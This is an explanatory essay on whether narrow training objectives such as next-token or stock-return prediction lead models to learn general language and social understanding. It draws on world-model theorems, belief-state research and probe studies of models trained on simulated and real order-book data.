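# Can training on a narrow objective produce general language and social understanding?

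## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Most machine-learning systems learn by getting better at one measured task. How much else they learn in the process is an old question in artificial intelligence. Training on a single task might give a system an understanding of language, people and the world in general, or it might teach only what the task rewards. Stock-market prediction is a useful example because the output is a single number, but its causes include a large part of human affairs.

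In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) read next-day newspaper accounts of 8,049 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets and sorted the moves by the cause the journalist gave. Journalists attributed over 36 percent of the jumps in the United States since 1900 to news about government policy, 23.5 percent to macroeconomic news and 11.2 percent to company news. Wars were a prominent cause in the first half of the twentieth century but have rarely been one since 1980. Newspapers had no explanation for 17 percent of the American jumps. The link between news and prices is harder to see on ordinary days. In a small random sample of those days, 43 percent of accounts gave no reason for the previous day's move.

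A rumour can move the stock market. On April 7, 2025, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, was asked on television about a 90-day pause in tariffs and gave a noncommittal answer. Accounts on X turned the answer into a report that Trump was considering a pause, and CNBC repeated it on air. American shares gained an estimated $2.4 trillion, then lost it within minutes when the White House denied the story (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump*). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reported a swing of 8 percent in about half an hour.

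If prices respond to wars, elections, rumours and fear, must a very good predictor of prices understand those things? Some researchers hold that predicting any data well enough requires a model of whatever produces the data. But the price record of April 7 contains only a spike and a fall, not what Hassett said, and a predictor could learn a good deal about the shape of such spikes without any concept of a tariff. The answer depends largely on what data the predictor gets, what it had already learned, and what we count as understanding.

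### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve a training objective, a measurable quantity such as the accuracy of the network's next prediction. Engineers usually write the objective as a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse, so training reduces it.

In next-token prediction, the objective behind modern language models, the network receives a sequence cut into units called tokens (for text, words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss over a sequence is

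L(θ) = −Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, aₜ is the token that actually came at position t, and p is the probability the network had given it. With natural logarithms, a token that the network rated at 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, one rated at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one rated at 0.05 adds 3.0. Confident mistakes are expensive.

The formula has no term for grammar, facts, people or even text. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) applies it to a simulated limit order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) does the same, turning each order into four tokens, one each for its type, price, size and the time since the previous order. The whole vocabulary is 53 symbols.

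Training often has two stages. Pretraining comes first and is a long period of training on broad data. Fine-tuning is shorter and adapts the pretrained weights to a narrower task. A model trained from scratch skips pretraining and starts from random weights. Reinforcement learning, unlike next-token prediction and ordinary forecasting, does not give the system the correct output. Instead, the system produces an output, such as a trade or a written forecast, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the system already produces at least occasionally, so its success depends heavily on the starting weights.

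### Three meanings of "narrow"

When people call a system narrow, they may mean that its objective is narrow, that its training data are narrow, or that its training started from scratch. A system can be narrow in one of these senses but not in another. Next-word prediction has as narrow an objective as any, with a single number as the score for each word, but its data are text on nearly every subject people write about. A language model fine-tuned to forecast returns (the percentage change in an asset's price over a period) has a narrow objective and narrow data in its last stage, but it starts from weights already trained on all that text.

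The quantity of data also needs to be distinguished from its content. *Financial Market Applications of LLMs*, by Richard Dewey and Ciamac Moallemi (The Gradient, 2024), cites an estimate by the trading firm Hudson River Trading that 3,000 stocks yield about 177 billion tokens of market data a year, and compares this with 500 billion for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The quantities are similar, but sentences have grammar, and their writers generally want readers to follow them. In markets, competition among traders tends to remove any pattern that would make the next price predictable, and much of what is left is noise.

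Three kinds of market predictor follow from these distinctions.

A price-only predictor starts from random weights and is trained on prices, trades or orders, with no text. Acero cites the example of TradeFM, a network with 524 million weights trained on billions of trades in more than 9,000 American stocks. Such a model can learn about an election only through the trading that the election causes.

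A news-and-returns predictor also starts from scratch, but its input is news text and its only training signal is returns. *Predicting Abnormal Returns From News Using Text Classification* (2008) labelled each press release by whether the price moved sharply, in either direction, at a fixed time afterwards. *Choosing News Topics to Explain Stock Market Returns* (2020) labelled each article with the company's return on the same day, so it explains returns more than it forecasts them. Such systems need not be designed to understand the text. The method in *Stock Market Prediction from WSJ* (2014), for example, does not use tools like sentiment analysis to interpret the newspaper's articles.

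A language-model-based predictor starts with a model already trained on general text and trains it further on market or event outcomes. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Stock Return Prediction Using Newsflow* (Guo and Hauptmann, 2024) does this with DeBERTa, Mistral and Llama. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) uses a looser version, in which the language model gets no further training. The model converts each day's headlines into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a regression maps the embeddings to returns. If a predictor of this kind can understand a sentence about a merger, it most likely learned to do so before the market training.

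| System | Objective | Data | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-only predictor | next price, trade or order | market records without text | scratch |
| News-and-returns predictor | return | news text paired with returns | scratch |
| Language-model-based predictor | return or event outcome | mostly text paired with outcomes | a model pretrained on general text |
| Language model in pretraining | next token | text on nearly every subject | scratch |

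### What would count as understanding

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that asking whether a network "understands" its input mostly causes confusion. They prefer to ask whether it contains a world model, roughly an internal representation of the process that produces the data, and whether it uses that model to make predictions. Experiments can answer these questions. For language and people, we can similarly name the abilities that would count as understanding.

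A reasonable standard for understanding language is that a system can work out what a new sentence means, even when individual words are misleading, and can use that meaning for more than one task. Suppose a headline reports that a court has thrown out a fraud case against a company. A system that has learned only to associate the word "fraud" with falling prices will treat this as bad news. One that understands the headline would avoid this mistake, and with little further training it could also answer who was accused and whether the charge still stands. Better return forecasts alone fall well short of meeting this standard.

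Social understanding covers two abilities that are easy to confuse in a market. The first is building a population model, which represents how a group behaves in aggregate but not what its members believe or want. The second is theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends, including beliefs that are false. Acero simulated a market with four types of artificial trader, including momentum traders, which buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A network that saw only the anonymous stream of orders learned a good population model, representing the mix of trader types behind the orders. It could not have acquired theory of mind from these traders, because they follow fixed rules and have no beliefs.

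The tariff rumour shows the difference between a population model and theory of mind. A population model might contain the pattern that shares jump on news of tariff relief and fall back if a denial follows. Someone with theory of mind who had watched Hassett's interview could infer that traders who saw only the headline believed something false, would buy because of it, and would sell when the White House denied the report. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936, as Baker and colleagues recall, that investors price shares according to what they believe others think. If he was right, reasoning about minds should help investors make money. But a model trained on price data might not learn to reason this way, because it can learn the jump and reversal as a pattern in the numbers.

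### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is behavioural, meaning what a system outputs for a given input. Chen and Glasserman asked their models for sequences of orders that would take a simulated order book from one given state to another, and between 95.5 and 99.4 percent of the answers obeyed every rule. But the models' forecasts of the next order varied with how the book had reached its current state, although in the simulation only the current state matters. In one case a model gave a cancellation at a certain price a probability of nearly 50 percent when the true probability was 10 percent. Correct answers therefore don't establish that a model has learned the process behind them. Li and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table and has no model of the game.

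A model can also score well for reasons other than the understanding being tested. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) raises this concern about language-model forecasts of returns. News articles repeatedly describe a company's lasting features, so an embedding may predict returns months ahead because it identifies the type of company, regardless of the day's news. Failures are also hard to interpret. A price-only predictor can output only prices or orders, so it couldn't answer a question about an election whatever it had learned.

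A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. The usual score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Acero's probe recovered the share of momentum traders with an R² of 0.92, against 0.42 for the same probe on an untrained network of identical design. The difference is what training contributed. For the rate at which orders arrive, the trained network scored 0.98 and the untrained one 0.93. The arrival rate could already be read from the input, and without the untrained network for comparison, a researcher would have concluded that the trained network had learned it. Li and colleagues include a similar check in their definition of a learned world model, which requires that no equally simple function can read the model from the raw input.

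A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires changing the network's activity and checking whether its output changes. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, whose activity tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, which showed that the unit affected the output. Probe results without such a test are weaker evidence. Chen and Glasserman report that some of their models did well on a probe test but still made wrong forecasts. A probe may also find nothing because it is applied to the wrong part of the network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) examines an order-book network in which probes for market quantities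 such as traded volume scored at most 0.06 on the activity passed between layers, but 0.50 to 0.61 on the network's running memory.

The remaining kind of evidence is transfer, which means improvement on a task or kind of data different from the one trained on, compared with a model that lacked that training. Acero pretrained a network on simulated markets, fine-tuned it on real orders in Amazon and Microsoft shares from one day in 2012, and tested it on Intel, Apple and Google. With the smallest amount of real data, its loss was 1.140, which shows transfer only because a network trained from scratch on the same data reached 1.275. With sixteen times as much real data, the advantage shrank from 0.134 to 0.053. So a study that finds no transfer may only have given the control enough data to catch up. A positive result also does not identify which part of the earlier training helped. The network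 may have learned something deep about markets or only become familiar with the format.

Transfer is also a stronger claim than generalisation, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) define a model as generalising when it does well on new examples from the population it trained on, and as transferring when it stays useful after the task, instrument or population has changed. A price-only predictor that does well on new orders from the same market and period has generalised. If its training also helps on shares it never saw, or on another exchange, it has transferred over a short distance. Language understanding would require transfer over a much greater distance, from prices to text, or from forecasting returns to answering questions about what an article means. Zhao and Ting judge that robust transfer is still uncommon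 outside language, even in computer vision and the physical sciences.

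## Why good prediction might require understanding

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known argument that prediction requires understanding. He said that a system can't predict the next token well unless it understands "the underlying reality" that produced it. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and Sutskever argued that a system could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

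Ilya Sutskever's main example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and begins to announce who committed the crime, and the next word is a name. The grammar is enough to tell a reader that a name is coming, but a reader who has followed the clues might also know which one. According to Alan Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever gave this example to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He used it to explain why a model that predicts the next word more accurately also understands more. He had given the same example months earlier on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), where he cautioned that understanding is a nebulous concept, whereas it is easy to measure how well a network guesses the next word.

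In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever also described text as a "projection of the world", a phrase that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports too. He pointed out that networks trained only on text, without any images, can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. Information about colour enters text slowly, but a network can learn it from enough text. Prices are also a projection of the world, so perhaps a network with enough price data could learn what produces them. We need a more exact version of the argument to tell whether this follows.

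### The minimum of the loss

Let p be the true probability distribution of the next token, given everything before it, and let q be the distribution that the predictor outputs. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution. D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's distribution is from the true one. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Training can't reduce the entropy, so all improvement comes from reducing the divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) applies the same split to models of images, video and mathematical problems. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the divergence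 "excess entropy" and argues that reducing it improves what a model can do.

Suppose that Sutskever's novel has five suspects and that the clues identify the culprit. The entropy of the name is then zero, so any loss is divergence. A predictor that follows the grammar but not the plot gives each suspect a probability of 0.2 and has a loss of 1.61, using natural logarithms. One that has narrowed the choice to two equally likely suspects has a loss of 0.69, and one that has worked out the culprit has a loss near zero. So a predictor can't reach the minimum without some way of telling who is guilty.

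The culprit's identity is an example of a latent variable, an unobserved fact that shapes the data. If s stands for the possible values of the latent variable, the true prediction is

p(next | history) = Σₛ P(s | history) · p(next | s)

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes optimal prediction in two steps. The predictor uses what it has observed to work out how probable each hidden state is, then converts those probabilities into a forecast of the next token. Researchers call the probabilities over hidden states a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's claim, call the intuition behind it natural but not formal, and use belief states to formalize it.

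The formula constrains only what the predictor outputs. A lookup table like the one in Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe example would also reach the minimum if it had an entry for every possible history. But nobody could build such a table for novels, since almost every long passage of text is new. A network has to make good predictions for passages that weren't in its training data, using far fewer weights than the table would have entries. This is why Sutskever emphasizes compression. A short description of many detective stories has to use whatever they have in common, including the fact that clues point to culprits.

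### Distinctions that don't change the prediction

The same formula also implies a limit on what a model can learn from training. The loss depends on the latent variables only through the prediction, so learning a distinction that never changes the prediction does not lower the loss.

A model might receive one of four equally common headlines and have to give the probability that the company's shares will rise the next day. The headlines are "Court throws out fraud case", "Company wins hospital contract", "Regulator opens fraud inquiry" and "Fire closes main factory". The shares rise with probability 0.6 after the dismissed case or the contract, and 0.4 after the inquiry or the fire. Identifying the headline takes two bits of information (two yes-or-no answers), but making the best possible forecast takes only one.

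| What the predictor tells apart | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 |
| Only the words "fraud", "contract" and "fire" | 0.683 |
| Good news and bad news | 0.673 |
| All four headlines | 0.673 |

The predictor that relies on single words does fairly well, but it has to give both fraud headlines a probability of 0.5. Doing better requires using the whole headline, so the objective favours some understanding of language. It favours no further understanding once the predictor can separate good news from bad. A model that treats the dismissed fraud case and the hospital contract as the same event has already reached the minimum loss, so learning the difference would not improve its score.

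*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. In the example, the bit "good or bad" is a sufficient statistic for the return. The network may still keep more than that bit, because the objective neither rewards nor penalizes extra information. It could keep information about hospitals by accident, or because that information was useful for another headline.

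However, even one bit of output can take a lot of work to predict. The name of one suspect out of five carries only 2.3 bits, but finding it may require reading a whole novel. Real headlines are also far more varied than these four, and sorting them all correctly would require handling negation, sarcasm, accounting and law. I don't think the small amount of information in a return settles the question alone. It matters more whether simpler cues, such as single words, give nearly the same forecasts, and how much of the return is predictable from news at all. Even if a predictor had to work out the full meaning of a headline, training wouldn't push it to keep the parts that don't affect the price, such as who was accused.

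A system that predicts a sequence has to preserve more information about what it has seen than a system that makes a single forecast. Shai and colleagues give a simple case, a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose an observer starts without knowing the position in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next digit must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, two positions in the cycle remain possible, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. The forecast for the next digit is therefore the same in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that will also have to forecast the later digit needs to keep the two cases distinct.

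Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, retains such distinctions. They trained one on a process with 36 different belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. So the network had learned more than it needed to predict the next token. But the full set of belief states could be read only from all the layers together, and was no longer present in the last layer, which only has to produce the forecast. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the activity just before the output contains a full belief state.

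Whether the details of the four headlines matter depends on how much of the future the system has to predict. A hospital contract might affect the shares again when the company reports its earnings, while a dismissed lawsuit might have no further effect. A model that forecasts a year of returns would then predict better if it could tell the two apart. But if two events lead to the same distribution of every later price, no amount of price data can teach a model to distinguish them. The comparison with colour fails here because text contains many traces of the difference between red and blue, so more text helps a model learn it.

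### Training can stop short of the minimum

Everything so far applies to a predictor whose loss is at or near the minimum. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explicitly states that if training succeeds, the divergence goes to zero and the loss equals the entropy of the data. But actual training uses limited data and a limited network. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that at very large scales, the loss of language models falls more slowly than the usual formula predicts. They studied 32 models and found that only one of three components of the loss kept falling reliably as models grew.

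The detective novel shows why the last part of the loss may be hard to remove. If the book has 100,000 words, working out the culprit lowers the loss by at most 1.61 on one of them, or 0.000016 per word on average. A slight improvement in predicting spelling, style or common phrases that lowered the loss by 0.001 per word would help about 60 times as much. Following the plot also helps predict other words in the book, so its total benefit is larger. Still, training can make a lot of progress through easier improvements first.

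The loss also doesn't show how much a model has left to learn. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* points out that nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on a given word is entropy and how much is excess without asking people what they would expect to come next. This is even harder with market returns, because no person knows the true distribution. A market predictor that stops improving may have found everything there is to find, or it may have missed something that a better reader of the news would have used.

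### What a capable agent must learn

A stronger argument starts from what a system can do, regardless of the loss it was trained on. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states. In each state s the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the state completely, that the probabilities never change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that there are at least two actions. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice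 between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

Under these assumptions, an outsider who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

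For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent handles goals of depth 51, and about 0.03 at depth 501. The bound shrinks as goal depth increases, even if the agent fails often. For rare events, the bound is large relative to their probability, so an agent can meet the conditions and still contain little information about those events.

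The proof uses a series of forced choices. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 70 percent of the time. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: in ten pulls, the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one of them with its first action. When r is 3, a competent robot will bet on more than three openings. As we raise r, it will at some point switch to the other bet, ideally at r = 7. We can infer from this switch that the robot estimates the chance of opening at about 0.7, although it never outputs a probability. Repeating this for each state and action gives the whole model.

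In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' behaviour, with a low average error that shrank as the agents handled longer goals. The theorem establishes that the agent's behaviour contains the information needed for a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. It improves on the Good Regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that a policy of taking the same action in every state would count as a "model" under the older theorem.

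Their result doesn't extend to agents that optimise only the next step. An agent trying to open the door immediately needs to know only which lever is more likely to open it. It would choose the same lever whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing definite about the transition probabilities from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind, so it needn't have learned them.

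Two later papers relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows agents that act partly at random, requires good performance only on average, and covers environments that the agent can't fully observe. In those environments, an agent that does well must have a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures. The one-step exception still applies, and, as with the four headlines, an agent need not distinguish situations that its goals never require it to tell apart. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the theorem to random behaviour and hidden states, but the goals in its proof refer to the hidden states themselves. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world.

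### Where a market predictor falls

A model that forecasts tomorrow's return falls outside the theorem because it takes no actions and has one fixed task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observations, from action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. A return forecaster is passive. Its objective also refers only to observed prices, and Cifuentes finds that knowledge of the hidden world is unnecessary in that case.

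The theorem does not cover such predictors, so it leaves open whether they learn anything. An agent that optimises the next step needs only to rank its options, while a predictor trained on the loss from the previous section has to give accurate probabilities. If the market's full state were visible, accurate probabilities for the next state would already be a world model. But traders' intentions and the events behind the news are hidden, and the predictor has to represent them only as far as they affect its forecasts.

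A trading system comes closer to the theorem's conditions. It takes actions, its orders can move the price, and it may have to plan over many steps, for instance to sell a large holding without driving the price down. But it usually has a single goal, profit, while the theorem requires many. Markets also change over time, which violates the assumption of fixed probabilities. If we could give such a system any goal we liked, such as reaching a certain holding while keeping the price within a certain range, and it succeeded at nearly all of them, there would be good grounds to think it had a model of how the market responds to orders. The model would cover the states its goals involve, which would be prices and holdings rather than sentences.

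### The analogy with evolution

Evolution offers a different reason to expect general abilities from a narrow objective. Natural selection favours traits only insofar as they lead to more descendants, yet humans evolved both grammar and an understanding of other minds. If selection for reproduction could produce language, perhaps selection for accurate market forecasts could too.

The usual reply is that our ancestors faced this narrow criterion in a broad environment. They had to find food, avoid predators, raise children and deal with allies and rivals. Language could help them reproduce because there were other people to talk to. Bacteria have been subject to the same criterion for far longer and have no language, so the criterion alone can't explain language. The environment matters for machines too. A chess program's entire environment is the board. In his conversation with Clearer Thinking,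 Sutskever said that people once expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do all sorts of other amazing things, but that such tasks turned out to be quite narrow.

Some theories hold that advanced cognition evolved because of particular pressures, such as the complexity of social life, but Richens and colleagues suggest that simple tasks could have been enough. On their account, an animal that had to succeed at varied navigation tasks on the first attempt, because failure meant death, would have needed a world model, which could then support other abilities, including social cognition. This is a reasonable account of how a general capacity for modelling might arise. But the agent in their proof is alone, and its world model contains only the places it can go and the effects of its actions, so it could not learn what others believe unless its environment also contained others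 with beliefs.

A predictor trained only on prices sees a stream of numbers, which reflects people only through their trades. The reply is weaker against a predictor trained on news and returns, because its input covers as many subjects as a newspaper. Its feedback is still narrow, since the articles describe courts, hospitals and wars, but training adjusts the network only according to how the share price moved next.

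## What models trained on prices and orders learn

How much a price-only predictor learns about people is hard to measure in a real market, because nobody knows the true mix of traders behind the orders or the best forecast anyone could have made from those orders. In October 2026, Acero avoided this problem by training networks on artificial markets whose hidden settings were known.

### Turning orders into tokens

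Acero's networks read each order as four tokens, for its type, price, size and the time since the previous order. Suppose a trader offers to buy 10 shares at three price steps below the lowest offer to sell, 0.2 seconds after the previous order. The tokens stand for "limit order to buy", "three steps away", "9 to 16 shares" and a range of waiting times that includes 0.2 seconds. (A limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it.) The vocabulary has 53 tokens, with 6 for the type of order, 22 for the price, 8 for the size, 16 for the waiting time and one for the start of a sequence.

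Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *TradeFM*, pack a whole order into a single token. In their worked example, someone offers to sell 750 Apple shares at $182.50, eight seconds after the previous event, while the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $182.48. The offer is 0.011 percent above the midpoint. The scheme has 16 numbered ranges each for price, size and waiting time, and this order falls into ranges 7, 7 and 11. Its token number is

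4,096 + (7 × 256) + (7 × 16) + 11 = 6,011

where the 4,096 marks an order to sell. Counting both sides of the market, and cancellations as well as new orders, there are 16,384 possible tokens.

Because the encoding expresses price as a percentage, orders for a $5 share and a $500 share can produce the same token. The network also receives a rough measure of how heavily the share trades and how far its price has moved since the morning, but not the company's name. This encoding makes it easier to apply what the network has learned about one share to another, but it also removes almost everything that could connect the orders to a particular business.

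### Four artificial markets

In the simplest of Acero's four markets, a computer draws each order at random and no order affects the next. In the second, each order makes further orders more likely for a while, so trading comes in bursts. The third contains four types of trader. Noise traders place orders at random. Momentum traders follow the direction of the price over the last 50 messages (orders or cancellations), and mean-reverting traders trade against it. A market maker keeps standing offers to buy and to sell. The fourth is a version of the second with some very large orders, sudden jumps in activity and a background level of activity that changes every 800 messages.

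Before each simulated session, the program draws the hidden settings at random. In the market with traders, the mix might be 60 percent momentum traders, 20 percent noise traders and 10 percent of each remaining type. The program then records 16,384 messages. The network receives windows of 512 messages, without the settings or the senders' identities, and learns to predict the next token. The main networks had 14.2 million weights, which is tiny for a language model, and trained on 1.6 billion tokens per market.

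For the simplest market, Acero could calculate the best possible forecast exactly, using the formula for latent variables given earlier. After 512 messages, the network's loss differed from this optimum by about 0.0003 nats per token, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.)

Nobody can calculate the best forecast for the other three markets, so Acero compared the network with an oracle, a predictor that already knows the hidden settings. The network's loss was higher than the oracle's by 0.003 nats in the bursty market, 0.011 in the market with traders and 0.009 in the changing market. Acero attributes these gaps entirely to the unavoidable extra loss from having to work out the settings from the orders. That is plausible given the result in the simplest market, but because the best possible loss is unknown, some of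 the gap could be the network's own error.

The network predicted better by drawing on long sequences of orders. In the market with traders, its average loss was 1.272, compared with 1.439 for a model that looks back only four tokens, the length of one order, and 1.255 for the oracle. The network closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the four-token model and the oracle. It couldn't have done this from the last order alone, because the mix of traders shows up only over many messages, in how orders respond to earlier price movements.

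### What the probes recovered

If the network forecasts this well, its activity should contain information about the hidden settings. Acero looked for this information with linear probes, using an untrained network for comparison as described earlier. As a second comparison, Acero predicted the settings from 22 summary statistics that a researcher might calculate from the same 512 messages.

| Hidden setting | Trained network | Summary statistics | Untrained network |
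|---|---|---|---|
| Share of momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Share of market makers | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Strength of bursts | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Speed at which bursts fade | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The scores are R² values. The share of market makers is easy to recover without training because market makers narrow the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is visible in the orders. Momentum traders are harder to detect because their individual orders look ordinary, and only the relation between an order and the preceding price movement identifies them. The difference between 0.92 and 0.52 is therefore the best evidence that the network had learned something about how traders behave. Acero gives scores for only these two of the four trader types. Since the shares add up to one, these two determine the combined share of noise and mean-reverting traders, but not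 the share of each.

Acero didn't change the network's activity to test whether it uses this information, but argues that such good forecasts would be impossible without using the hidden settings. This is a strong argument that the network uses the information, though perhaps not in the form the probe reads.

Economists normally estimate the strength and duration of bursts by finding the settings that make the observed orders most likely. On windows of 512 messages, a linear readout of the trained network estimated both with errors 2.7 to 4.5 times smaller than this method's. The standard method works well on windows eight times as long, but the network needed less data because it had learned during training which settings were common.

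### Variety of markets and quantity of data

Acero then examined what a network needs to learn this and found that more weights made little difference. A network with 150,000 weights came within 0.004 nats of the lowest possible loss in the bursty market, and networks with between 0.8 and 31.5 million weights were indistinguishable.

The number of different market settings in the training data mattered far more. Acero kept the training data at 400 million tokens and varied how many settings of the bursty market it came from. A network trained on a single setting had a loss of 3.57 nats on new settings, worse than the roughly 2.43 nats from guessing evenly among the symbols allowed at each position. The network had memorised one setting and gave high probability to the wrong symbols in others. With 256 settings, the loss fell to 1.34 nats, as low as with a new setting for every session.

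The training objective rewards a network for inferring the settings from the orders only when the settings vary. If every session has the same settings, the network can build them into its weights. The probe results are consistent with this explanation, since for the strength of bursts, networks trained on 16 or fewer settings scored no better than an untrained network. Acero didn't repeat the experiment with the mix of traders, but the same reasoning applies. A network trained on only one mix wouldn't need to represent it.

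This matters for real markets, where it is easy to collect more data but hard to collect more variety. A billion orders from one calm month may contain fewer kinds of market than a much smaller sample that includes a crash. The results also show that a network trained on one market can do poorly in another. A network trained only on the market with traders had a loss of 3.16 in the simplest market, compared with 1.34 for a network trained on the simplest market itself. A network trained on a mixture of markets did nearly as well in each market as the network trained only on that market.

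### A population model without minds or words

Acero's study shows that a population model can arise from prediction alone, but the model was imperfect. When Acero fed the network's own orders through the simulated exchange, the gap between buying and selling prices drifted from the true distribution by an average of 4.9 price steps in the market with traders, compared with less than 0.03 in the two simpler markets. Small errors in the network's orders changed the order book, which led to further errors.

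The simulated traders had no beliefs, but training on real traders might not have made much difference. If people who believed a false rumour sent the same orders as programs that follow the price, telling them apart would not improve the network's predictions. If the believers sold as soon as someone denied the rumour, the network would need only the size of the group and its usual timing to predict the sales, not what the rumour was or that it was false. Standard tests of theory of mind involve predicting what a person with a false belief will do or say, and such a question can't be expressed in a vocabulary of 53 order symbols.

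No token in the training data refers to a company, a court or a tariff, so even if the network learned how a lawsuit changes trading, nothing in the data would connect that change to the word "lawsuit".

The simulators are also much simpler than real markets, and Acero doesn't claim that real orders come from such a tidy set of trader types. A network trained only on simulations forecast real Nasdaq orders from one day in 2012 better when the simulations resembled those orders more closely. Adding the changing market to the training mixture reduced the loss on order sizes from 1.60 to 0.91, but simply counting how often each size occurred that day would have given 0.90. For waiting times, the network's loss was still 2.81, against 1.95 for a simple count. Acero also applied the probe for trader types to the real orders. Its readings varied over the day, but there was no true mix of types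 to check them against.

### Real orders

*Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* is the nearest equivalent of Acero's probe study for real markets. It studies a network with 8.2 million weights, trained on four years of orders in eight large American stocks. The researchers couldn't look for hidden trader types, so they looked for quantities they could calculate from the data, mainly order-flow imbalance, which is the net pressure to buy or sell at the best prices over the last several hundred messages. A probe on the network's running memory recovered this imbalance with an R² of 0.59, against 0.01 for an untrained network and 0.12 for a complete snapshot of the current order book. The network therefore kept information about recent trading that the book no longer showed. The result also held for JPMorgan and Oracle shares, which weren't in the training data.

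This study includes the causal test that Acero's lacks. The researchers took the average difference in the network's memory between periods of heavy buying and periods of heavy selling, and added it to the memory at various strengths. The more they added, the higher the probability the network gave to a buy order coming next. Random changes of the same size served as a control. So the network uses information about buying and selling pressure to predict orders, but that information did little to help forecast prices. A linear readout of the memory predicted the price change over the next 25 messages with an R² of 0.04, about the same as a readout of the visible order book.

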